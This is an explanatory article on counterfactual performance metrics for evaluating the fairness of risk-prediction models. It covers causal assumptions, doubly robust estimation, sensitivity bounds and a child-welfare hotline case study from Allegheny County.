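# Counterfactual performance metrics for evaluating fairness, and their practical limits

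## What is changed and what is held fixed

A counterfactual performance metric estimates how well a predictive model would do for a group of people under conditions that nobody observed, such as if no one had received treatment, if the same people had belonged to another group, or if the group had contained a different mix of people. Researchers in statistics, medicine and computer science use these metrics to judge whether a model works equally well for different groups, such as Black and white patients or women and men. Ordinary fairness evaluations use the outcomes that occurred, which can be misleading. For example, a hospital that treats the patients its model flags will prevent some of the events the model predicted. Counterfactual metrics can correct for such distortions, but they require assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm.

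### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of the models at issue use a person's covariates (age, past diagnoses, criminal record and the like) to produce a risk score, which is an estimate of the probability of an outcome such as a return to hospital, a new arrest or a missed loan payment. A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no prediction, so that staff might flag everyone whose score is above 0.5. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, catalogued the fairness measures used for such predictions, and most of the common ones can be calculated from one small table. In the invented example below, a hospital has scored 100 patients in each of two groups, and the outcome is a return to hospital within a month.

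| | Group A, returned | Group A, did not return | Group B, returned | Group B, did not return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 48 | 10 | 48 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged. It is 20% in Group A (12 of 60) and 36% in Group B (27 of 75). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model missed, which is 25% in Group A (10 of 40) and 40% in Group B (10 of 25). Both are observed error rates because they use the outcomes that occurred. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome. In Group A, 30 of the 42 flagged patients returned (71%), compared with 15 of 42 in Group B (36%). Calibration describes the score before anyone applies a threshold. In a calibrated score, for example, about 70% of people who receive a score of about 0.7 go on to have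 the outcome.

The hospital's model satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates across groups, regardless of what happens afterwards. It fails both conditions of equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

Criteria like these can conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a risk tool used in the criminal courts. It found that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool's precision was about the same for each race. Both findings were correct. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, when the outcome is more common in one group and prediction is imperfect, no score can be calibrated within each group and also balance its errors across groups. The same conflict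 applies to counterfactual error rates, although they are calculated from different outcomes than ordinary error rates.

### Outcomes under another treatment

Suppose that nurses at the invented hospital visited half of the flagged patients in Group B at home, chosen by coin toss, and that the visits always prevented a return to hospital. Of the 21 visited patients, 15 would otherwise have returned, and the table counts those 15 as false positives. Without the visits, Group B's flagged row would have shown 30 true positives and 12 false positives, the same as Group A's, and the model's error rates would have been equal in both groups.

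*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) gives a school example of this. A model predicts perfectly who will fail an exam without a tutor, but tutoring clashes with the girls' sports practice, so only boys get tutors, and every tutored boy passes. The boys' observed false positive rate is then higher than the girls', although the model was right about everyone. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out a similar problem with calibration, where a model can appear to overestimate risk even if it is well calibrated for people who go untreated.

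The vocabulary for handling this comes from causal inference. "Treatment" covers any decision or intervention that a prediction informs and that can change the outcome, whether a visit, a tutor or an investigation. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y⁰ without the treatment and Y¹ with it, and only one of them ever comes to light. A counterfactual error rate puts Y⁰ where the observed outcome Y used to be. With Ŷ for the prediction and G for the group, the counterfactual false positive and false negative rates of group g are

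cFPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, G = g)

cFNR(g) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, G = g)

Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who received treatment, so estimating these rates requires three assumptions. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) states them for performance measures in general.

- **Consistency**: the outcome observed for an untreated person is that person's Y⁰. It fails if one person's treatment affects another's outcome, or if the word "treatment" in the records covers several different things, which Boyer and colleagues think particularly likely in electronic health records.
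- **Exchangeability**: the recorded covariates include everything that influences both treatment and potential outcome. Among people with the same covariates, those who got the treatment would then have fared like the others without it.
- **Positivity**: every kind of person has some chance of going untreated.

Together, these assumptions let the analyst learn about Y⁰ from untreated people with the same covariates X, in symbols E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y | X, untreated]. At the invented hospital, the coin toss secures exchangeability and gives every flagged patient an even chance of no visit, so the analyst can count each of the 21 unvisited flagged patients in Group B twice. Fifteen of them returned and six did not, so doubling gives 30 and 12, which is correct. (Dropping the visited patients without reweighting the rest would give a false positive rate of 6 in 54, or 11%, which is wrong in the other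 direction.) If the nurses had instead picked patients who looked frail, without recording frailty, doubling would give a wrong answer and the analyst could not detect the error from the data. If the nurses had visited every flagged patient, there would be no unvisited flagged patients to count.

Coston and colleagues concede that no test can confirm exchangeability, but argue that the assumption is reasonable where the records hold most of what the decision-makers saw. For positivity, they suggest leaving out cases nearly certain to receive treatment, since nobody needs a risk score to decide those. That is sensible, but the metric then describes a narrower population. With real data, analysts replace the doubling with weights from a statistical model, or with doubly robust estimators, which combine a treatment model with an outcome model and need only one of the two to be right.

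Questions about group membership often call for a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, sketch one for college admissions. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, opportunities affect both academic preparation and the score on an admissions test, and the college decides on the basis of race and score. To imagine an intervention, the analyst replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value, such as another race, and recomputes every variable that depends on it. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, note that potential outcomes can be derived from such a model but not the reverse, because the equations carry more assumptions. Rahmattalabi and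 Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, warn that slight errors in these extra assumptions can have a large effect on the verdict about fairness.

### Three changes an evaluator can imagine

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort causal definitions of fairness into two families, according to whether the analyst alters the decision or the protected attribute. In their college admissions example, a criterion from the first family requires the college to admit the same proportion of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted. (This criterion uses the potential outcome under admission. Which potential outcome to use depends on what the decision-maker needs to know, and for most risk scores it is Y⁰.) A criterion from the second family requires that, among applicants with the same race and test score, the college admit the same proportion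 as it would if their race had been different. They proved that a policy required to satisfy criteria from either family will almost always produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could otherwise achieve. The proof covers the criteria as constraints on decisions and leaves open whether they are useful as measurements.

Researchers disagree about what it would mean to change a person's race. Mitchell and colleagues contrast two positions. Judea Pearl allows counterfactuals such as "if they had been white" without an account of how the change would come about, while Miguel Hernán and James Robins allow only well-defined interventions, such as changing the name on a résumé. Rahmattalabi and Xiang take the stricter position and propose changing only how a decision-maker perceives the attribute. This makes the question answerable but narrower, since an experiment that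 changes names measures only discrimination in response to names.

An evaluator can also hold the treatment and the attribute fixed and change the composition of the group. Suppose that in both groups a model errs on 30% of patients with several chronic illnesses and on 10% of everyone else. If such patients make up 20% of one group and 60% of the other, the overall error rates are 14% and 22%. Weighting the patients so that those with several chronic illnesses make up the same share of both groups removes the gap. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, say that in such a case the control variable, here chronic illness, explains the difference in performance. They caution that the gap can vanish even if the model is bad at chronic illness because its training data held too few such patients.

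| What is changed | What is held fixed | What is compared | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment: everyone goes untreated | Each person's group, covariates and prediction | Error rates against Y⁰, between the actual groups | Outcomes, treatment records, the covariates behind treatment decisions, and untreated people of every kind |
| Group membership, or a signal of it such as a name | The person's other covariates, or only the background factors behind them | Predictions for the same person before and after the change | Access to the model; also a structural causal model if covariates are to change too |
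| The group's mix of covariates | The model, and its performance at each value of the covariates | Performance between groups after weighting | Outcomes and covariates, with enough overlap between the groups |

### One name for two questions

The phrase "counterfactual fairness" is used both for criteria that imagine a different treatment and for criteria that imagine different protected attributes. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced the attribute version in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which requires that the distribution of possible predictions for a person stay the same if that person's protected attributes had been different. In 2020 Coston and colleagues used the phrase as the heading for their criteria based on Y⁰, but stated that they do not consider interventions on the protected attribute. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2023),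 Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson use cFPR and cFNR, as defined above, for groups formed by several attributes at once. They write of the method that imagines people with a different race or gender that "we do not take this approach".

Coston and colleagues object to making predictions as if a person's protected characteristic were different, mainly because the causal assumptions are difficult to establish for socially constructed characteristics. They also argue that this approach can deny people help. For example, a girl may be likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A prediction made as if she had always been male may show a low risk, so she would not get the tutor who would make up for that neglect. This argument is convincing when a high score brings help, but much weaker when it brings detention. In that setting, the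 treatment-based rates also have a limitation, because they take each group's Y⁰ as given, however unjust its causes.

The two lines of work therefore address different questions, and their shared name has already caused confusion. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a software toolkit that includes a Python translation of Wastvedt and colleagues' method. Souligne and Subbian describe that method as "estimating outcomes under alternative demographic conditions while holding relevant covariates constant", and its results as showing how predictions would differ if people had been randomly given other identities. Yet the definitions they print condition on Y⁰ and on people's actual group membership. A second paper on the toolkit, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (2026), reports cFPR and cFNR "under the counterfactual scenario of randomized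 group membership".

The misreading probably comes from a later step, in which the software randomly reshuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Reshuffling breaks the statistical link between group and error, but it doesn't estimate what the model would have predicted for a Black woman had she been a white man.

Error rates under another group membership can be defined coherently, but they need a different formula. Rahmattalabi and Xiang define "causal equalized odds" partly by comparing P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | Y(0) = 0) with P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 0), where the 0 or 1 in parentheses is the group to which a decision-maker perceives everyone to belong. The analyst must estimate both the prediction and the outcome again for the imagined group, whereas a cFPR keeps each person's actual group and prediction. A model might equalize these counterfactual error rates by using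 the group label to correct for a blood test that reads higher in one group. Switching the label would still change the model's predictions for many people, so equal rates don't prove that group membership has no influence on the predictions.

### Covariates that are themselves consequences

Researchers who all change the attribute can still disagree about what to hold fixed. At the college, suppose the equations imply that belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers an applicant's test score by ten points, and that the college admits everyone who scores 70 or more. An applicant from that group scored 65. If the evaluator switches her race but holds her score fixed, she has 65 both times and the decision does not change. A college that looks only at scores will pass this check for every applicant, whatever the scores reflect. If the evaluator instead holds fixed the unobserved background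 factors behind her score and recomputes the score, it rises to 75 and she is admitted.

Both procedures are currently used under the same name. *CAFP* (2026), which describes how to correct a finished model's outputs, uses a simplified criterion that switches the attribute and leaves the other features unchanged. This assumes that any unfair influence of the attribute shows up directly in the prediction, which is clearly not so in the college example. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) instead recomputes the remaining attributes after the switch.

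Carey and Wu set out the standard terms for these choices. D is the decision, S is the test score, and r and r′ are two races.

- The total effect, E[D(r′)] − E[D(r)], lets everything downstream of race change.
- The controlled direct effect, E[D(r′, s)] − E[D(r, s)], sets the score to a chosen value s for everyone.
- The natural direct effect, E[D(r′, S(r))] − E[D(r)], leaves each applicant with the score that he or she would have had as a member of race r.

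For the college that looks only at test scores, both direct effects are zero but the total effect is not. "Holding covariates fixed" could refer to either direct effect. Which effect matters depends partly on whether a gap that arises through test scores is morally acceptable.

Epidemiologists met this difficulty before machine learning researchers did. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, gives the usual advice to adjust for confounders, which influence both cause and outcome, but generally not for mediators, which lie on the path between them. With race as the cause, that leaves little to adjust for. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* cites the argument that everything researchers measure about a person's social and physical condition comes after race in a racially stratified society, so adjustment may remove part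 of the effect under study. It also matters when in life socioeconomic status is measured. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, show that after adjustment for early-life status, the remaining race difference can, in some contexts, be interpreted as the inequality that would persist if the groups had started from equal socioeconomic positions. Adjusting for adult status changes what the remaining difference means. They stress in their *Rejoinder* (2014) to commentators that such interpretations do not require imagining a change in race itself.

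Rahmattalabi and Xiang deal with timing by fixing the moment at which a particular decision-maker perceives the attribute. An evaluator may hold fixed only what was settled before that moment. Suppose interviewers give women lower scores because of their gender, and the firm then hires strictly by interview score. An evaluator who holds the score fixed will find no effect of gender on hiring, because the discrimination is already in the score. Choosing a later moment lets the evaluator hold more of the record fixed, which makes exchangeability more plausible but leaves any earlier unfairness undetected. Positivity can also fail. If every woman in the applicant pool has a doctorate and every man has only a master's degree, no analysis can separate the effect of gender from that of education.

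Recomputing the covariates avoids the problem with the interview score, but it requires causal knowledge that is seldom complete. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, observe that in many applications the data and available causal knowledge together do not determine a single value for an attribute-based measure, so they estimate upper and lower bounds.

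Case-mix adjustment has the same ambiguity. Weighting two groups to have the same distribution of insurance status or prior diagnoses may remove the effects of unequal access to care, and whether that is appropriate depends on whether the evaluation is of the model or of the care. This ambiguity affects counterfactual error rates much less, because their covariates are used to make treated and untreated people comparable. A consequence of group membership, such as a thin medical record, belongs among those covariates if it influenced both who received treatment and who would have fallen ill without it.

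## A child-welfare hotline: error rates had no one been investigated

In a hypothetical hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, a model flags 100 calls in each of two groups of families. If the agency did nothing, all 200 families would be the subject of another call within six months. An investigation always prevents the second call. The agency investigates 70 of the flagged families in the first group and 40 in the second, choosing at random. An evaluator then finds 30 repeat calls in the first group and 60 in the second, so the model's observed precision is 30% in the first and 60% in the second. The model looks much worse for the first group, even though it correctly predicted what would happen to all 200 families without an investigation.

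The evaluator can correct this by weighting, as with the hospital's home visits. In the first group, 30% of flagged families went uninvestigated, so each uninvestigated family counts 1/0.3 times, and 30 repeat calls become 100. In the second group, 60% went uninvestigated, so each counts 1/0.6 times, and 60 repeat calls also become 100. Precision is then 100% in both groups.

Coston and colleagues did this with real calls to the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which opens an investigation of the family, or to screen it out. The data cover more than 30,000 calls with over 1,000 features each. Some features describe the call, such as the type of allegation and the worker's own ratings of risk and danger. Others come from county records on everyone connected with the call, including their age, race, criminal record, behavioral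 health history and past contact with child welfare. The treatment T is investigation, and the outcome Y is another call about the family within six months, called a re-referral.

Earlier work on the county's calls had predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home. Coston and colleagues could not use that outcome because it is recorded only for families the county investigates. The records therefore contain no information about placement without investigation.

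The researchers trained two models, neither of which was the county's own tool. The "observational" model was trained on all the calls and estimates E[Y | X], the risk of a repeat call under the agency's past decisions. The "counterfactual" model was trained only on screened-out calls and estimates E[Y | X, T = 0], the risk if the agency does nothing. The difference matters most for families whom investigations help. Few of them have repeat calls after an investigation, so the observational model scores similar families as low risk, and a screener who trusted it would screen out their calls.

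### From definitions to data

Coston and colleagues define four measures in terms of Y⁰, which here means a repeat call if nobody investigates. One is the cFPR from the previous section. The others are:

- The counterfactual true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1), is the share of families with a repeat call under no investigation whom the model flags. It equals 1 − cFNR.
- Counterfactual precision, P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of flagged families who would have had a repeat call under no investigation.
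- Counterfactual calibration holds if, among families with scores between r₁ and r₂, the average of Y⁰ is close to the middle of that range.

To compare groups, the evaluator calculates each measure separately within each group.

None of these can be read off the records, since Y⁰ is missing for every investigated family. The three assumptions from the previous section make them estimable. The true positive rate can first be written as a ratio of two averages:

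P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1) = E[Ŷ Y⁰] / E[Y⁰]

The evaluator uses calls that played no part in training, so the prediction Ŷ depends on nothing but the covariates X. That allows averaging over families with the same covariates first:

E[Ŷ Y⁰] = E[ Ŷ · E[Y⁰ | X] ]

= E[ Ŷ · E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0] ], by exchangeability

= E[ Ŷ · E[Y | X, T = 0] ], by consistency

Positivity guarantees that there are uninvestigated families of every kind to average over. The last line contains only recorded quantities. The same steps without Ŷ give the denominator. If m(X) stands for E[Y | X, T = 0], the results are

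- cTPR = E[Ŷ m(X)] / E[m(X)]
- cFPR = E[Ŷ (1 − m(X))] / E[1 − m(X)]
- precision = E[m(X) | Ŷ = 1]

and calibration compares the average of m(X) in each range of scores with the scores themselves.

### Three estimators, each built from the last

The simplest way to use these formulas is the plug-in estimator. The analyst fits a model m̂(X) to the uninvestigated calls and averages its predictions over all calls, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on m̂. If m̂ gives each of the 100 flagged families in the first group a risk of 0.8 when the true risk is 1, the plug-in estimate is 80 repeat calls instead of 100.

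Inverse-propensity weighting does not need an outcome model. It estimates the propensity score π(X), the probability of investigation given the covariates, and weights each uninvestigated call by 1/(1 − π̂(X)). The weights in the opening example were 1/0.3 and 1/0.6. The result depends on the accuracy of π̂. An analyst who believed that the agency investigated 50% of the first group, when it investigated 70%, would get 30/0.5 = 60 repeat calls instead of 30/0.3 = 100.

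The doubly robust estimator starts from the plug-in prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors. For call i it calculates

φᵢ = m̂(Xᵢ) + [(1 − Tᵢ) / (1 − π̂(Xᵢ))] × (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))

For an investigated family the second term is zero, and φᵢ is just the model's prediction. For an uninvestigated family, the second term is the amount by which the prediction missed, scaled up to cover similar families whom the agency did investigate. Summing φᵢ over the first group's 100 flagged families, whose true total is 100, gives these results:

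| | Propensity model right (70%) | Propensity model wrong (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model right (risk of 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Outcome model wrong (risk of 0.8) | 80 + 30 × 0.2/0.3 = 100 | 80 + 30 × 0.2/0.5 = 92 |

If the outcome model is right, there are no misses to correct, so bad weights do no harm. If the propensity model is right, the weighted misses make up the whole shortfall. If both are wrong, the estimate is off by 8, which is less than with either simpler method. The outcome model falls short by 20 and the faulty weights recover only 60% of that, so the remaining error is the product of the two models' errors (40% of 20). The method therefore works well with flexible machine learning, whose errors shrink slowly as data accumulate. If each model's error shrinks at least as fast as n to the power −1/4, the product shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and the analyst can calculate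 ordinary confidence intervals, provided the models are trained on different calls from the ones they score.

Substituting φᵢ for the missing Y⁰ gives the four measures. For example, the true positive rate is the sum of Ŷᵢφᵢ divided by the sum of φᵢ, and precision is the sum of Ŷᵢφᵢ divided by the number of flagged calls.

Doubly robust estimation protects against a badly fitted model but not against a missing covariate, such as the unrecorded frailty in the hospital example.

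Boyer and colleagues extend the approach in a way that helps auditors, showing that an evaluator can estimate a model's counterfactual performance even if the model is misspecified or uses fewer covariates than the evaluator needs for exchangeability. An evaluator with data on race or mental health records can therefore properly evaluate a risk score that leaves them out. They suggest that weighting may be the better of the two simpler methods when the outcome is very rare or when analysts know more about how people came to be treated.

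### Why the untreated cases are not enough

The simpler method of scoring the model only on screened-out calls, for which Y⁰ is known, gives inaccurate error rates because screened-out families differ from investigated ones. It was already a standard way to evaluate counterfactual models.

If each group in the opening example also had 50 families that the model failed to flag, that the agency left alone, and that someone called about again, the model would catch 100 of the 150 families at risk in each group, a true positive rate of 67%. Among uninvestigated families only, it would catch 30 of 80 in the first group (38%) and 60 of 110 in the second (55%). The evaluator would report a 17-point gap even though the true rates are equal, because investigators removed more of the model's correct predictions from the first group than from the second.

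Coston and colleagues note that the county's screeners are more likely to screen in a call when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. These families also have the longest records, so a model may distinguish high risk from low risk better among them than among families with short records. If so, the model's performance on screened-out calls is a poor guide to its performance on screened-in calls.

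### Equalizing the wrong error rates

To check their method against a known answer, Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in two groups with the same distribution of risk. Treatment cut risk by 90% for those who received it, but it reached 40% of one group and 71% of the other. Without treatment, 40% of all cases would have had the bad outcome; with treatment given at these rates, 17% did. The observational model looked better than the counterfactual one when evaluated on observed outcomes, but it was worse when evaluated on the true Y⁰. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth. Adding treatment as a feature of the observational model did not fix the problem.

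This test favored the method because there were no hidden variables and the fitted models had the same form as the equations that generated the data. It shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they may not hold at a hotline.

Coston and colleagues' more important result came from trying to make a model fair. They took the counterfactual model, whose counterfactual error rates were the same in both groups, and applied a standard adjustment that equalizes observed error rates. They used generalized error rates, which average the scores instead of counting how many pass a threshold. For example, the generalized false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with the outcome.

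| | Group treated more (71%) | Group treated less (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed false negative rate, before | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Observed false negative rate, after | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual false negative rate, after | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual false positive rate, after | 0.30 | 0.34 |

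The adjustment, which was meant to promote fairness, closed a small gap in the observed rates but opened a larger one in the counterfactual rates, which matter for deciding whom to help. It also raised the counterfactual false negative rate in both groups, and raised it more in the group that had received less treatment to begin with, making the original inequality worse.

How much the adjustment widens the gap depends on how effective the treatment is and how unevenly it is given. The headline figures assume a very effective treatment, which cuts risk by 90%, and a strong bias in who gets it. The gap after adjustment is then 6 points. In the paper's appendix, halving that bias reduced the gap to 3 points. When treatment cut risk by 70% instead of 90%, the gap was about 1 point, no bigger than before the adjustment.

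### When equal observed rates are enough

The same paper works out when an evaluator could safely ignore the difference between observed and counterfactual metrics. Precision is the easiest case. Observed precision is counterfactual precision minus the share of flagged cases in which treatment prevented the outcome (net of any in which treatment caused it). So if groups have equal observed precision, they have equal counterfactual precision only if this net share is also the same in each group.

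In the opening example, 70% of flagged families in the first group and 40% in the second were investigated. Suppose a developer tries to close the gap between 30% and 60% observed precision by loosening the model for the second group until its observed precision is also 30%. If 40% of flagged families there are still investigated at random, then of every 100 flagged families, 60 are not investigated and 30 of those have repeat calls, which implies a counterfactual precision of 50%. The groups now have the same observed precision, but half of the flagged families in the second group would have had no repeat call without an investigation, compared with none in the first.

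Coston and colleagues prove results of this kind for the overall rate of the outcome, for precision and for equalized odds. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal cFPR and equal cFNR across groups. In each case they state a balance condition and prove that, if parity holds for the observed measure, it holds for the counterfactual one exactly when the balance condition is met. For equalized odds the condition is long, because treatment changes both who counts as an error and how many people are in the denominator. They also give a simpler set of requirements that is sufficient:

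- the observed outcome is equally common in every group;
- so is Y⁰;
- among people with the same prediction and the same Y⁰, every group is equally likely to get treatment;
- the joint distribution of prediction, treatment and Y¹ is the same in every group.

The last requirement alone means the groups have the same flagging rate, the same treatment rate and the same risk under treatment. A real agency will rarely meet all three conditions. Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that some racial groups are more likely to face intervention in child welfare and criminal justice, even at the same level of risk. An even-handed agency could also fail if its services work better for one group than another. The balance condition might still hold if several differences happened to cancel exactly, but there is no reason to expect that.

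These theorems do not rely on exchangeability. An evaluator who doubts that the records are complete may be unable to estimate counterfactual error rates, but that doubt does not justify treating equal observed error rates as a substitute.

### The county's calls

On the real calls, the ranking of the two models depended on how they were scored. The observational model looked better when scored against observed outcomes, and the two looked about equal when scored only on screened-out calls. Under the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model separated high-risk from low-risk families better and was better calibrated, while the observational model underestimated risk.

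The comparison by race changed similarly. Against observed outcomes, the counterfactual model appeared poorly calibrated by race. Coston and colleagues attribute this to Black families being more likely to be investigated, which reduced their risk of a repeat call and made the model's scores for them look too high. Against the doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, and the observational model's scores were too low for both.

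The evaluation is partly circular. For investigated families, φᵢ is the outcome model's own prediction, and the outcome model in this evaluation was the counterfactual model itself, so it was bound to look well calibrated on those calls. Only the screened-out calls could provide evidence against it, and generalizing from them to the investigated ones depends on exchangeability. Coston and colleagues had no true Y⁰ to check against, so they used decisions that caseworkers made later.

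Caseworkers decide whether to offer a family services, and in the most serious cases the child is placed outside the home. If caseworkers judge risk competently, families who reach these later stages should have higher risk scores than families who were screened out. The counterfactual model's scores rose in that order, but the observational model put more screened-out families in the high-risk range than families from any other category.

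Coston and colleagues also measured how well each model, trained on repeat calls, predicted these later decisions. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen family with the outcome scores higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Observational model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for placement outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| AUROC for acceptance for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |
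| Share of placed cases flagged, if the model flags half of all calls | about 50% | 73% |

The observational model flagged half of the placed cases, no better than a coin toss. It missed the rest because it had learned that families like these seldom have repeat calls but did not account for the county's intervention, which kept those calls rare.

This is good evidence against the observational model. It is weaker evidence that the doubly robust error rates are right, since a model can rank families sensibly and still misstate their risk. It also relies on the caseworkers' judgment as the standard, and that judgment may be biased. It is even weaker evidence about fairness, because the harmful adjustment described above appears only in the simulation. Coston and colleagues did not repeat the adjustment with the county's calls, because the base rates and error rates there were already balanced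 by race.

### What screeners know that the records lack

Coston and colleagues' defence of exchangeability depends on the county's records containing most of the information screeners use. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) provides some evidence that they do. Screeners and supervisors in the county said they focus mainly on the children's ages and the allegation, both of which are recorded.

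Other evidence points the other way. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in verbatim transcripts of discussions that caseworkers who disagreed with a score often justified themselves by saying that the algorithm lacked context and gave too much weight to the past. That context might be a detail in the caller's story, or a grandmother who has just moved in. If it influences the decision and also predicts a repeat call, but no field in the records captures it, exchangeability fails.

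The error can be large. Suppose that screeners, going by what callers told them, investigated the 70 most worrying of the first group's 100 flagged families. All 70 would have had a repeat call without an investigation, but only 15 of the 30 left alone did. The true counterfactual precision is 85%, but weighting gives 15/0.3 = 50 families, or 50%. If screeners learned more from callers in one group than in the other, this mistake would also create or hide a gap between the groups. An agency can check for it directly only by choosing at random which calls to investigate.

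### Bounds in place of a single number

One response is to give up the single number. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace exchangeability with a limit on how badly it fails. Applied to the hotline, their simplest version says that among families with the same covariates, the risk the investigated ones would have faced without an investigation is at most Γ times the risk of the uninvestigated ones. (A second number sets the lower limit. In what follows it is 1, so investigated families are at least as risky.) The overall risk without investigation then satisfies

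m(x) ≤ P(Y⁰ = 1 | X = x) ≤ m(x) × [1 + π(x)(Γ − 1)]

When Γ is 1, both ends of the interval equal the ordinary estimate. In the example just given, m is 0.5 and π is 0.7. Setting Γ at 1.5 gives a precision between 50% and 67.5%, which still excludes the true value of 85%. The interval reaches that value only when Γ is 2. If the agency had investigated 40% of the flagged families instead of 70%, the interval at Γ = 1.5 would have been narrower, from 50% to 60%. Heavier intervention in a group therefore makes it harder to learn how that group would have fared without it.

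True and false positive rates are harder to bound than precision, because the unknown risks appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Rambachan and colleagues show that standard software can compute the bounds by solving an optimization problem, and they also derive bounds for the difference between groups.

They tried the method on 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and the bank could observe defaults only on those. If the recorded covariates explained who got a loan, a credit score had an AUROC of 0.637. If the other applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, or from barely useful to fairly good.

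Their comparison of income groups shows how such bounds can help a fairness audit. The score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The two groups' intervals did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69. Dismissing the gap therefore requires arguing that applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people with loans. The AUROC, by contrast, was nearly the same in both groups (0.616 and 0.603), and its intervals already overlapped almost entirely at Γ = 1.25.

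The analyst has to choose the value of Γ. Rambachan and colleagues suggest two ways to derive the limits from data: using a related outcome that is visible for everyone, such as default on a credit card, or exploiting the random assignment of cases to decision-makers. If calls reached the county's screeners more or less at random, comparing strict and lenient screeners would provide some information about the families that only the strict ones investigate. Otherwise Γ is a matter of judgment. That is still better than assuming exchangeability, which is almost certainly false to some degree, because people who know the hotline can argue about whether 1.5 is plausible.

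### The county's tool in 2025 and 2026

The county still uses a risk model at its hotline. The tool has supported screeners and their supervisors since August 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (current in October 2026). But the tool has changed in ways that make the 2020 results hard to apply to the current version.

The biggest change is in what the tool predicts. The first version predicted both repeat calls and removal from the home. Later versions dropped repeat calls because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, as the department explained in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The tool that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe estimates the probability that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the county investigates,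 so it predicts Y¹, the outcome under treatment. An evaluator could adapt the formulas by exchanging the roles of investigated and uninvestigated families, but would then be estimating error rates had everyone been investigated, instead of no one.

This makes it hard to choose an outcome. Repeat calls are visible whether or not the county investigates, so they allow an estimate of Y⁰, but the county considers them a poor sign of serious harm. Removal is closer to serious harm, but it happens only after the county steps in and is partly the agency's own decision. In the ABA Journal article *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Sarah Morris, a lawyer who works with Colorado's office for parents' counsel, says that this kind of model predicts how likely a biased system is to remove a child. If she is right, low error rates in predicting removal would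 partly measure how well the model imitates that system.

Positivity is also doubtful here. State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so no data can show what happens when such a report is ignored. Screeners have discretion only over the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. For these, Rittenhouse and colleagues explain, the tool recommends an investigation by default if the score is above 17 out of 20 and a child is 16 or younger, and a supervisor must approve any decision to screen the call out. The more closely staff follow this rule, the fewer high-scoring families go uninvestigated, and the less data there is for evaluating the tool. If 5% of these families go uninvestigated, each of those counts 20 times in the weighted estimate. A handful of unusual families can then determine a group's estimated error rate, especially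 if the evaluator divides the groups further, for instance by both race and sex.

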